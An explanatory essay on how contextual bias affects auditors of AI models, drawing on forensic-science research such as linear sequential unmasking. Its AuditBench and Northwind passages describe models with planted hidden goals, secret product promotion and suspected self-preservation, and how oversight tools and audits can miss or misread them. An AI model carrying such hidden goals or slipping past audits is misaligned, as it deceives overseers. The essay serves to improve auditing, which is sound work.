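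The second experiment gave people a better chance of catching errors. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, a participant gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and gave a new probability. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes and gave a final one. About half the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

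The web research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including in a later group who could earn $15 for each correct answer. In the 2026 version of *Confirmation Bias*, one participant reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Finding nothing against an answer is good evidence only if the search would probably have uncovered a mistake. Experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer, so these searches would often have missed a mistake.

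Participants who saw only GPT-4's answer were right 74% of the time, and those who also received its research questions were right 73% of the time. A separate group of ten people who used web search without any AI also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answers seems to have pulled people's scores towards GPT-4's own 75%. A reviewer who defers to the model repeats its mistakes, so deferring is nearly useless for checking the model, even though it is a sensible way to answer questions when the model is usually right.

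The experiment is weaker evidence that confirmation bias caused the rise in confidence. Everyone in the two main groups saw GPT-4's answer, and the researchers did not randomly assign the ten people who worked without it. People who had never seen GPT-4's answer might also have become more confident in the same wrong answers, because the web may contain misleading support for them. Recchia and colleagues add that experts, or people using stronger methods of oversight, might do better.

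Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly. Recchia's team suspects that people answered the questions they could and deferred to the model on the rest, although harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. If the team is right, the advantage of working with a model over using the model alone will shrink as models come to know everything their users know.

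Recchia and colleagues extend this concern to a reviewer deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned. The reviewer may be inclined to believe the model from the start, because it is usually right about other things and the reviewer's employer would welcome a good result.

### When an extra tool makes an auditing agent worse

Auditing agents can also do worse with a tool than without one. Sheshadri and colleagues measured this on the 56 models in AuditBench, using an investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The investigator could chat with the target model in all 13 configurations and had an extra tool in 12 of them. It audited every model 16 times in each configuration, and an audit succeeded if one of the investigator's ten guesses matched the planted behaviour.

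| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target model continues raw text, helper model writes the prompts | 58.0% |
| Target model writes the user's messages, helper model writes the prompts | 53.2% |
| Target model continues an answer already begun, helper model writes the prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three methods without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
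| Honesty steering (changing activations to make answers more honest) | 22.3% |

The researchers had refined the tools with quick tests of whether their output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. A tool could do well in these tests and still not help the investigator, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Part of this gap is unrelated to bias. For example, in two thirds of the audits that offered the plain version of text continuation, the investigator never used it. A sparse autoencoder also found features related to programming contests in a model that cheats on coding tests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

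The Petri summaries had an effect much closer to contextual bias. Petri had run its conversations from a standard set of scenarios, many about high-stakes sabotage. After reading the summaries, the investigator questioned the target model about a third as often as it did without them. In half of the audits with summaries, it used its questions to test ideas from them, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. It almost never raised that possibility without the summaries.

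The overall drop was small, but the results for some behaviours changed a lot. With the summaries, the investigator identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 without them. But it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60 without them. Someone who tested the summaries only on the first behaviour would have concluded that they greatly improve audits.

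Honesty steering often made models confess to misalignment they did not have, and the investigator spent its time following up these false leads. The investigator could also misread accurate evidence. Some models had learned to become more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and even when the Petri summaries described this directly, the investigator took it for sycophancy, possibly because sycophancy is a much more familiar flaw.

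Tools can also point the investigator agent to the right subject. In one version of the model that opposes AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits without an extra tool, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. In both the good and the bad cases, the tool's output changed which questions the investigator asked. This helped when the output pointed to the right subject, but an auditor cannot know in advance whether it will.

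Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

### New answers that are no more accurate

*Would this change your answer?* tested more capable readers on behaviour that nobody had planted. The paper introduces CHIVE, a system that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations with a model, then edits the prompt and reruns it many times to find the cause. In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function that picks random numbers. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs. When CHIVE renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma did so in only 1 of 30.

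The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. A second model, the predictor, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. The scores below give the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

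| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Each tool still reversed between 8% and 16% of Opus's yes-or-no answers, mostly towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not. The introductions in the code-review experiment had a similar effect.

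The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. Opus seems to have treated the lack of a stated causal link as evidence that there was no connection, much as some of the freelancers treated an unsuccessful search as evidence that GPT-4 was right.

Descriptions can also mislead by suggesting a plausible but wrong explanation. A user asked Gemma what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in its prompt. Given only the conversation, the predictor identified that setting as the only place the name appeared, and gave a 56% probability that changing it would change the behaviour. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is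 one. After reading them, the predictor wrongly lowered its estimate to 32%. In another case, the descriptions correctly revealed that Gemma was repeating a memorised explanation, and the predictor's estimate rose from 25% to 72%.

This is a hard test for the tools, and in practice anyone with access to the model could just run the edit. The same kinds of tool have helped auditors find planted flaws, where a concept absent from the conversation stands out. But auditors also use them to investigate something they already suspect, such as that a model knows it is being tested. The CHIVE paper points out that the tool then corroborates an existing hypothesis. An auditor who already has a hypothesis can easily read a vague description as support for it.

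### Bias cascade and bias snowball

In a full audit, an agent often reads a tool's answers and writes a summary, and a person then reads the summary and writes a review. Dror distinguishes two ways bias can spread through a sequence like this.

In a bias cascade, the same biasing information reaches several stages of an investigation. For example, a crime scene investigator who knows that a suspect has a criminal record may collect different samples because of it. The investigator may then mention the record to the fingerprint examiner, whose judgement it can also bias.

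In a bias snowball, each stage also passes on its own biased conclusion. Suppose a DNA examiner knows that a witness has identified the suspect, and this influences their reading of an unclear sample. The fingerprint examiner then hears about both the witness and the DNA result. The DNA result seems to confirm the identification independently, but it partly reflects what the witness said. If *X* is the original information and *A* and *B* are the biases that the first two stages add, the third stage receives *X* + *A* + *B* in a snowball, compared with only *X* in a cascade.

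Dror explains the danger with the "Swiss cheese" model from accident research. Each safety check is like a slice of cheese with holes in it. When a fault gets through one slice, the next usually stops it because its holes are in different places. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If they err independently, all three miss the same error only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If a shared bias makes them miss exactly the same errors, 20% get through, the same as with one reviewer. A cascade lines up the holes in this way. Dror argues that in a snowball, the bias can grow strong enough to get through a check that would have stopped the original bias.

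Dror supports the distinction with examples but has not measured how much a bias grows from stage to stage. The experiments with Claude Haiku 4.5 cover only the step from a tool to an agent, and those with the freelancers cover only the step from a model to a person.

### One finding, from the tool to the reviewer

Both effects can occur in a single audit. Suppose a developer suspects its model of secretly promoting products from Northwind, a cloud company, and says so in the brief. The auditing agent finds a conversation in which the model recommended Northwind's database to a small shop. The database is cheap and suits the shop, so the model may have recommended it on its merits.

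The agent asks an activation oracle, "Is the model trying to promote Northwind?" The oracle answers "Yes", which it might have said even if it had been given no activations. The agent then rereads three other conversations that mention Northwind and classifies all of them as promotion. In its summary, the agent writes that "activation analysis and four conversations" point to a hidden preference. A human reviewer reads the brief and the summary, opens two of the conversations, finds them convincing and confirms the agent's conclusion.

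| Reader | From the cascade | Added by the snowball |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The suspicion, in the agent's question | Nothing yet |
| Agent | The suspicion, in the brief | The oracle's "Yes" |
| Human reviewer | The suspicion, in the brief | The oracle's "Yes" and the agent's reading of four conversations |

The cascade is that the suspicion alone could have biased both the agent and the reviewer, even if the agent had never used the oracle. The snowball began when the agent treated the oracle's answer as a finding and interpreted the other conversations in light of it. A manager reading the final report will see an activation analysis, four conversations and a human confirmation, but the suspicion left only the text of the conversations uninfluenced. In that text, the model recommended a cheap product to people who may well have wanted one.

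The difference matters to anyone trying to fix the process. Removing the suspicion from the reviewer's copy of the brief would not be enough, because the reviewer would still learn of it from the agent's summary, along with two conclusions that the suspicion had helped to produce. The process can also loop back. If the reviewer asks for more examples, the agent may ask the oracle how the model hides its preference for Northwind, a question that assumes the preference exists. Dror describes similar loops in criminal cases, where prosecutors go back to the police or the laboratory and press them to reconsider their conclusions.

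The same process can clear a model that does have a hidden goal. Suppose the brief describes the audit as a routine check, and the agent uses an oracle that answers "No" to almost everything. The agent may take the answer as reassurance and stop after a few conversations. The reviewer then receives a short summary with no suspicious transcripts, and has little reason to ask for more.

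## Which information does an auditor need, and when is it counted twice?

An auditor choosing what to test needs wide access to information about the target model. Someone judging whether a particular transcript shows a hidden goal needs much less, and can do without knowing what the developer suspects. Forensic scientists disagree about how much case information examiners should see, because some believe that withholding it makes examiners less accurate.

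### The argument that context helps

In *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, Curley, Munro and colleagues make a detailed case for giving examiners context. They argue that real casework contains more matches than non-matches, so a hint that points towards the suspect will usually be right. They also argue that a rational person combines new evidence with existing beliefs, and that an examiner who knows nothing about a case may run useless or even harmful tests. In their *Reply* to a critic, they add that context can serve as a sanity check, since a result that makes no sense given the case may reveal a mistake in collecting or storing the evidence.

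*More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015) raises the same possibility with an analogy from statistics. Statisticians often choose a slightly biased method because its estimates are usually closer to the truth.

Curley and colleagues also cite experiments in which context did no apparent harm. In one, examiners declared more matches when the crime was serious, but their overall accuracy did not change. Unchanged accuracy doesn't rule out harm, though. If the test contains both matching and non-matching prints, extra correct matches can offset extra false ones in the total, and false matches can put innocent people in prison.

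### The test for task relevance

The criminologist William Thompson (2020) objected in *Commentary on Curley et al. Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions* that Curley et al. had no clear definition of relevance. He prefers the definition adopted in 2015 by the National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the US Justice Department.

Let *E* be the evidence, *H* the hypothesis that two prints come from the same finger, and *C* some further information about the case. *C* is task-relevant if at least one of these is true:

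*P*(*E* | *H*, *C*) ≠ *P*(*E* | *H*)

*P*(*E* | not *H*, *C*) ≠ *P*(*E* | not *H*)

Here *P*(*E* | *H*) is the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis is true. The examiner asks whether a piece of information changes how likely these marks would be if the suspect left them, or if someone else did. The curvature of a surface matters because it distorts the print. A confession is irrelevant to this question, since the suspect's finger leaves the same ridges whether or not the suspect confesses. The confession does make it more likely that the suspect left the print, but the jury can take that into account without a fingerprint examiner.

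Curley and colleagues reply that these probabilities are hard to estimate, especially the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false. That is a fair objection to putting a number on a match, but a weaker one to the test, which only requires the examiner to decide whether the information would change the probability at all. Curley and colleagues also point out that practitioners disagree about relevance, citing a survey in which about 20% to 30% of forensic analysts would review a confession.

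### The criminalist's paradox

Thompson accepts that context can make an examiner more accurate. In *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* (2011), he describes an examiner who can't decide whether a smudged print matches, then hears that the suspect has confessed to touching the object, and reports a match. Most confessions are true, so the examiner is more likely to be right. But a jury that hears about both the confession and the match counts the confession twice. Thompson calls this the criminalist's paradox, because an examiner who tries harder to be accurate can make the court more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

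Josiah Sutton's rape conviction shows how two weak pieces of evidence can support each other. The victim identified him as the attacker, and a DNA analyst reported that he could have contributed to a mixed sample. The analyst knew about the identification before running the test, and the victim knew about the DNA result before testifying. Later DNA testing ruled Sutton out.

Curley and colleagues accept that the paradox is an important argument but suggest it may be only theoretical if the court still reaches the right verdict. However, nobody knows in advance which confessions are false. Independent evidence is most valuable when the rest of the case is wrong, and an examiner who has been influenced by the rest of the case can't provide it.

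They also suggest telling jurors which pieces of evidence depend on each other. This may be easier in an AI audit than in a courtroom, because an auditor can save the exact text a language model received before it gave its verdict.

### One finding counted twice

Suppose one in ten models of a certain kind has a hidden goal, so the odds before the audit are 1 to 9. The auditor finds a transcript that is four times as likely to come from a model with a hidden goal as from one without. The odds rise to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

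The auditor then asks an activation oracle whether the model has a hidden goal, describing the transcript in the question, and the oracle answers "yes". Suppose a "yes" from this oracle is normally also worth a factor of 4. A human reviewer reads the transcript and the oracle's answer and agrees, and the manager counts that as another factor of 4.

| Evidence the manager counts | Odds | Apparent probability |
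|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Transcript | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Transcript and oracle | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Transcript, oracle and reviewer | 64 to 9 | 88% |

If the oracle and the reviewer merely echoed the transcript, the probability is still 31%. The correct factor for the oracle's answer takes into account what the oracle had already been told:

*P*("yes" | transcript, hidden goal) / *P*("yes" | transcript, no hidden goal)

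If the oracle answers "yes" whenever the question describes such a transcript, "yes" is equally likely with or without a hidden goal, and the factor is 1. An oracle that gets some information from the activations might answer "yes" 60% of the time when there is a hidden goal and 40% when there isn't. The factor is then 1.5, and the probability of a hidden goal rises to 40%. The full factor of 4 is correct only if the transcript had no effect on the oracle's answer after accounting for whether there is a hidden goal.

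The developer's suspicion can cause the same error before the audit starts. If an engineer became suspicious after reading this transcript, an auditor might raise the starting odds because of that suspicion and then multiply them by 4 for the transcript.

Withholding irrelevant information doesn't prevent every case of double-counting. *The relevance principle from a causal perspective* (Gebharter and Sikorski, 2026) gives the example of a contaminated DNA sample. Contamination counts as relevant under the Commission's test, so the DNA expert should allow for it. But if the defence lawyer then raises it in court, jurors may discount a result that the expert has already discounted.

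An audit could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a transcript shows a model recommending the cloud company Northwind, as its developer had instructed. The judge therefore gives the transcript little weight. A reviewer who notices the instruction may then reduce that weight again and dismiss the whole finding. To prevent this, the judge can list what it has already taken into account in its verdict.

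Gebharter and Sikorski also consider a stricter rule, under which an expert uses only extra information that the final decision-maker will not have. This prevents double-counting, but the expert would sometimes have to ignore facts they understand better than anyone else. Gebharter and Sikorski show that the rule is unnecessary in the contamination case if the decision-maker understands how the pieces of evidence depend on each other.

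### Thompson's threshold model

Context can also change how much evidence an examiner requires before declaring a match. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, calculated how this affects the value of a match. He assumed that examiners rate the similarity of each pair of fingerprints on a scale. Pairs from different fingers average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and pairs from the same finger average 3.52, with a standard deviation of 1.54. An examiner reports an identification above 2.97, an exclusion below 1.21, and an inconclusive result in between. Thompson chose these numbers to fit the results of the FBI's 2011 test of 169 examiners.

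With these thresholds, an identification is about 500 times as likely for prints from the same finger as for prints from different fingers. If the examiner lowers the identification threshold to 2.75, that ratio falls to about 250, and at 2 it is about 39. The ratio falls because the examiner was already catching most of the true matches, so a lower threshold can't add many more, while false matches were so rare that even a small increase multiplies their number.

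Thompson then modeled a simple court with one eyewitness, who identifies 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. The court convicts if the eyewitness and the examiner both identify the suspect. If the eyewitness identifies the suspect but the examiner's result is inconclusive, it convicts half the time. When the examiner lowers both thresholds by about one standard deviation, from 3.00 and 1.25 to 2.00 and 0.25, the court convicts 74.4% of guilty suspects instead of 62.4%, and 6.3% of innocent suspects instead of 1.6%.

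Most of this increase in false convictions comes from the lower exclusion threshold, which turns many correct exclusions into inconclusive results that this court treats as a coin toss. With Thompson's numbers, lowering only the identification threshold to 2.00 would raise false convictions from 1.6% to about 1.9%. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) describes his analysis as proof that lower thresholds can markedly increase the risk to innocent people. That is true of the model, but the size of the increase depends heavily on how a court handles inconclusive results. Thompson also acknowledges that little is known about how examiners set thresholds in real cases.

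The model also supports part of the argument for giving examiners context. Thompson gave one point for each correct verdict, and subtracted one for acquitting a guilty suspect and ten for convicting an innocent one. If 10% of suspects are guilty, the same change in thresholds lowers the score from 77 to 33 per 100 cases. If 90% are guilty, it raises the score from 31 to 47. So an examiner who knew how strong the other evidence was could in theory do better by adjusting the threshold. Thompson doubts that examiners can judge the strength of that evidence well, since they mostly hear about the case from the police and prosecutors. He adds that any examiner who adjusts the threshold should at least disclose it.

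Language models appear to shift their thresholds too, as they did in the code-review experiment. Prevalence also matters when testing auditors. If every model in a benchmark has a planted flaw, a judge can improve its score by flagging flaws more readily. A developer who used that judge on mostly sound models would get many false alarms.

### Why auditors need wide access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should have access to a model's internal workings, documentation, code, training data and earlier test results. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models could do little more than send prompts and read the replies.

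They give three reasons for providing this background information: it helps auditors design tests, offers clues about possible problems, and helps trace a problem to its source. An auditor who knows what the developer has already tested can spend the time on something else. An auditor who learns that the people who produced the training data were unrepresentative can look for the social biases this might have caused. Researchers found hateful and abusive material in widely used datasets by examining the data directly.

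The 2025 auditing game supports this argument, since the only team without training data was the only one to fail. But the NLA researchers' agents won less often when they had all the data.

Information that helps an auditor decide where to look can also suggest what they should expect to find. Thompson recommends dividing forensic work between a case manager and a separate analyst. The case manager learns everything about the case, talks to the police and chooses the tests. The analyst carries them out, knowing only the facts that the examination requires. In an audit, the person or agent planning the investigation could have the whole file, while the judge grading a transcript received only a small part of it.

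### Sorting the audit file

The Commission's test can help decide what that judge should receive. The test is whether an item changes how likely the transcript would be, either if the model had the suspected goal or if it didn't.

| Item | Use in judging a transcript | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Needed to observe | They are the evidence |
| System prompts | Needed to interpret | The model may simply have followed an instruction |
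| Training data | Needed to interpret | A faulty batch of examples may explain an odd habit |
| Developer's suspicions | Only suggest an answer | They do not affect what the model would write |
| Earlier audit results | Mixed | A tool's error rate helps interpretation, but an earlier verdict suggests an answer |
| Release date | Only suggests an answer | It tells the judge which verdict would be convenient |
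| Model's name and reputation | Only suggest an answer | They affect how suspicious the judge is before reading |

System prompts contain the developer's standing instructions to a model, and a judge who does not see them could make a serious mistake. If the developer told the model to recommend Northwind, for example, the judge might mistake the model's obedience for a secret loyalty.

Training data is the hardest item to handle. Mistranslated training examples made Claude Opus 4.6 answer in Russian, and seeing them explains a habit that might otherwise look sinister. But in the auditing game, the training documents stated the flaw, so anyone who read them first would read it into the rest of the evidence. Like a suspect's fingerprint in a forensic comparison, training data is necessary but can bias the person examining it, so the auditor can only delay looking at it.

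Some items belong in different rows for different people. Whoever runs an activation explainer has to know which model is being audited, because the explainer must fit that model, but the judge reading the explainer's output usually doesn't. A judge may need the date on which the training data ends, which is different from the release date, because it can explain why a model denies that a recent event happened.

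A developer's suspicion may be based on real evidence, such as a strange conversation that an engineer saw. The auditor can include that conversation among those given to the judge, without saying which one caused the concern.

### Searching for a goal and comparing two prints

A fingerprint examiner is asked whether a particular finger left a particular mark. An auditor looking for a hidden goal first has to work out which goals are worth testing. The Commission's formulas require a hypothesis, *H*, so the auditor can't apply its test until they have one.

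Forensic scientists face a similar problem at crime scenes. In a 2025 article in Undark, the journalist Laura Spinney describes the Sydney Declaration, in which 16 forensic scientists complained in 2022 that their profession had been reduced to analysing samples without any context. They want scientists to examine the scene, form hypotheses and direct the collection of evidence. Spinney illustrates the potential benefit with a Scottish case from 2017. Laboratories had routinely swabbed only the surface of guns, but a ballistics specialist working with DNA and fingerprint experts took one apart and found blood inside. The blood led to a man connected with an illegal firearms network. In response to the declaration, Dror proposes letting scientists examine the scene and having different people analyse the samples.

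The Royal Statistical Society's *Communicating and Interpreting Statistical Evidence* distinguishes investigative advice from evaluative expert opinion. Auditors can use a rumour to decide what to investigate, because a false rumour mostly wastes time at that stage. It does more harm when someone is deciding what a transcript means. Auditors should write down the goal they suspect the model has and test that hypothesis on new transcripts, because they already used the old ones to choose it.

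An auditing agent without the file would still have expectations from its training. It might look first for flattery or sabotage because people write about them so often. The developer's suspicions could broaden its search, or narrow it to the wrong subject. Because an agent can start each run afresh, the auditor can run some searches with the developer's suspicions and others without them, then test the hypotheses from both.

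## How does linear sequential unmasking work, and how could an audit use it?

In linear sequential unmasking (LSU), an examiner judges the evidence and records that judgement before receiving further information in a fixed order. Its designers meant it for information that examiners need but that can bias them, such as a suspect's fingerprint. Training data raises the same problem in an AI audit. There is little evidence that LSU makes final decisions more accurate, but it preserves a first judgement that later information cannot have influenced.

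### From DNA mixtures to all expert decisions

In December 2007, eleven forensic scientists and academics met in Washington to discuss how expectations affect DNA analysis. A DNA profile lists the variants, called alleles, that a person has at certain places in their DNA. When a stain contains very little DNA, or DNA from several people, the analyst has to judge which alleles are present and who they came from. An analyst who knows the suspect's profile may make these judgments in whatever way fits that profile.

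Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed that the analyst work in this order:

1. List the alleles in the stain, estimate how many people contributed to it, and judge how likely the test is to have missed an allele. Write down which alleles would include or exclude a person.
2. Look at the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim of a sexual assault, and work out what is left for the unknown contributor.
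3. Calculate how common people who fit that description are in the population.
4. Look at the suspect's profile.

By the last step, the analyst has committed to what would count as a match. Laboratories already work this way when they have no suspect and search a database for one, so the group saw no practical obstacle.

The proposal also divides the work between a case manager and an analyst, as Thompson, a member of the group, recommends. Krane and colleagues suggested a formal barrier between the two because a case manager can easily reveal information to the analyst by accident.

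Under the 2008 procedure, analysts could revise their first reading as much as they liked after seeing the suspect's profile, provided they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive, since a documented change may still be a biased one. Under their version, LSU, examiners also state how confident they are in their first analysis, and they face limits on changing it. The researchers suggested several possible limits:

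- The examiner may make only a certain number of changes, or change only a certain share of the analysis.
- The examiner may add to the first analysis but not delete anything from it.
- The examiner may revise low-confidence judgements, but changing a high-confidence one requires a blind review by a colleague, or is forbidden.

In the Mayfield case, a ban on deletions would have stopped Green from altering five of his original points, but not from adding five that did not exist. A rule based on confidence seems better, because a hesitant first impression of a blurred print ought to be easy to correct. But examiners who want to keep their options open can mark everything as doubtful. As a partial solution, Dror and colleagues suggest that when an examiner has many low-confidence judgements, several examiners could assess the evidence independently and reach a consensus before any of them sees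 the suspect's sample.

Dror and the psychologist Jeff Kukucka published an expanded version, LSU-E, in 2021. It also covers experts who don't compare two samples, such as pathologists and crime scene investigators, and aims to reduce random error as well as bias. These experts receive many kinds of information with no obvious order, so LSU-E ranks items by their biasing power (how strongly they push the expert towards a conclusion), objectivity (how little room they leave for different interpretations) and relevance (how essential they are to the task).

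*Operation Makalu air crash* (Dahal, Chaudhary and Agrawal, 2022) applies the criteria to identifying the dead by their teeth. Asking relatives whether the deceased had lost an upper right tooth is strongly biasing, because it suggests the answer. A photograph of the teeth is more objective than a chart that someone has filled in. Records of fillings and crowns are more relevant than a history of gum disease.

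### How an examiner fills in the worksheet

LSU-E leaves many decisions to the laboratory, so *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet for applying it. The user enters an item of information and its source, then rates its biasing power, subjectivity and irrelevance from 1 to 5. An item with high ratings should come late or not at all. The user then explains the ratings and writes down how to limit any harm.

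The researchers suggest ratings for common items, based on published experiments:

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspect's sample, for comparison | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Ranked list from a fingerprint search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The suspect's sample and the confession are both strongly biasing, but the sample rates very low for irrelevance and the confession very high, so the laboratory would delay the sample and withhold the confession. The ratings also vary from case to case. For example, a pristine crime-scene sample would score 1 or 2 for subjectivity, and a very poor one would score 5.

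Quigley-McBride and colleagues fill in the worksheet for the Mayfield case as an example. Their plan is to analyse and document the print from Madrid before anything else. A second analyst would run the search for candidate prints, shuffle the results and hide the scores. The main examiner would compare the prints, record a decision and then see the original ranking. Changing the decision at that point would require a written justification.

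A laboratory could also set a cut-off score and withhold anything above it. The researchers don't propose a number because cases and disciplines differ too much.

The analyst is the wrong person to fill in the worksheet, because rating an item means reading it. The Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence (CSAFE), which funded the work, recommends completing the worksheet before the information reaches the analyst. But CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) also describes the procedure as effective at any point in the analyst's work. That seems optimistic, since analysts who have read about a confession will still remember it after rating it.

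### LSU delays information that blinding would withhold

LSU's designers insist that it differs from blinding, in which the examiner never receives a piece of information. Under LSU, the examiner receives all the relevant information, but as late as possible and only when it is needed. Dror and colleagues did not ban revisions outright, because the suspect's print may draw attention to a genuine mistake in the first analysis. LSU-E separately recommends withholding irrelevant information.

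Dror illustrates the importance of order with a row of three symbols: an "A", a symbol that could be either a "B" or a "13", and a "14". People who start from the "A" on the left tend to read the middle symbol as a letter, while people who start from the "14" on the right tend to read it as a number. Both groups see the whole row, but the symbol they see first shapes how they read the middle one.

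Dror applies the same reasoning to theories about a case. Before they arrive, crime scene investigators often hear what the police think happened. He would have them examine the scene and form their own hypothesis first, and then compare it with the police's. An auditor could likewise examine the evidence and form a hypothesis before learning what the developer suspects, and then compare the two.

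### Does LSU improve decisions?

Direct tests of LSU are rare, and the older experiments that its supporters cite tested something slightly different. In a 1984 experiment by Larry Miller, twelve students trained in handwriting analysis, four of them already qualified to testify in court, examined three forged cheques. Six students received biasing information and handwriting from one suspect, and four of them wrongly concluded that the suspect had signed the cheques. The other six received handwriting from three suspects, without the biasing information, and all six correctly cleared every suspect.

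If four of the twelve were going to make this mistake anyway, all four would end up in the first group by chance only about 3% of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, but Miller changed both the information and the number of suspects, so either or both could have caused it. He also withheld the information from the second group entirely, so the experiment does not show what happens when examiners receive it later.

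The psychologists Verena Oberlader and Bruno Verschuere tested whether delaying irrelevant information reduces bias. In their study, 308 members of the public received some instruction and then used a standard scoring tool to judge how likely a fictional offender was to commit another crime. Some participants read irrelevant information about the case before using the tool, some read it afterwards, and some never saw it. The information biased participants' judgements equally whether they read it before or after using the tool.

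Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride objected that LSU-E would have excluded irrelevant information altogether, and that the researchers had told participants the correct score, which real experts are not given. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, reply that experts in their field have little guidance on what is relevant and probably use irrelevant information often. They say they gave participants the correct score so that everyone would start from the same point. They accept that future studies should use experts and test all of LSU-E, including the documentation of changes.

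The objections are fair, but the correct score also makes the result more instructive, because participants could see an unbiased answer and still moved away from it when they read something irrelevant. Delaying information can protect an examiner's first judgement, but it does little for the final one if the examiner is free to change it, so there is good reason to report both.

The order in which experts see relevant information may also make little difference to their conclusions. Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, gave participants cases of death from a single gunshot, where an autopsy alone gives little indication of whether the death was suicide, homicide or an accident. Order made little difference, because participants who started with the autopsy changed their conclusions to fit the circumstances of the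 death when they learned them. These changes may have been correct, since the circumstances are proper evidence of how someone died. The researchers suggest that order also matters little when the autopsy settles the question. LSU would then help, if at all, in cases between these extremes.

Eyewitness research gives reason for caution about laboratory results. Merlino, Al Namer and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of Gaze Behavior in Sequential Versus Simultaneous Presentation of Signatures*, note that laboratory studies mostly favoured showing witnesses one face at a time over a whole line-up at once. Later studies of real police line-ups gave mixed or opposite results. Merlino and colleagues tested the sequential method on signatures because nobody had done so, but their published summary gives no results.

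According to Quigley-McBride and colleagues, a growing number of forensic laboratories use LSU, though few have published accounts of how they do it. This growing use suggests that LSU is workable, but not that it makes examiners more accurate. Quigley-McBride and colleagues also cite a study in which mock jurors gave more weight to experts who had followed procedures like LSU, so a laboratory could gain credibility from using it without becoming more accurate.

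### Objections and replies

Two forensic scientists objected soon after the 2008 proposal. Jeffrey Wells wrote that nobody knew how often DNA analysts were biased, so a laboratory that adopted the procedure could not tell whether it helped. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner, argued that many of the supporting experiments had used students, and that a hasty solution might cause worse problems than the bias. Krane and colleagues replied that scientists in most other fields routinely blind themselves and that the procedure costs almost nothing, and they advised using it when in doubt.

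Wells's point is harder to answer. A laboratory can count how often its examiners change their minds after each new item of information only if it has a record of their first judgements. To find out whether the changes were improvements, it also needs cases with known answers.

The claim about cost is doubtful, because a case manager takes up part of another person's time and a small laboratory may have nobody to spare. Jeanguenat, Budowle and Dror (2018), in *Practical Ways to Address Cognitive Bias in Forensic DNA Decision Making*, accept that DNA laboratories must weigh such measures against their costs and working constraints, and mention a strong technical review as an alternative. DiCiro and Sreenivasan (2025), in *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases*, recommend LSU-E to psychiatrists and psychologists who assess people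 for the courts, but admit that it takes extra time and effort. They write that finding the least biasing order may be impossible when a file contains decades of disordered records.

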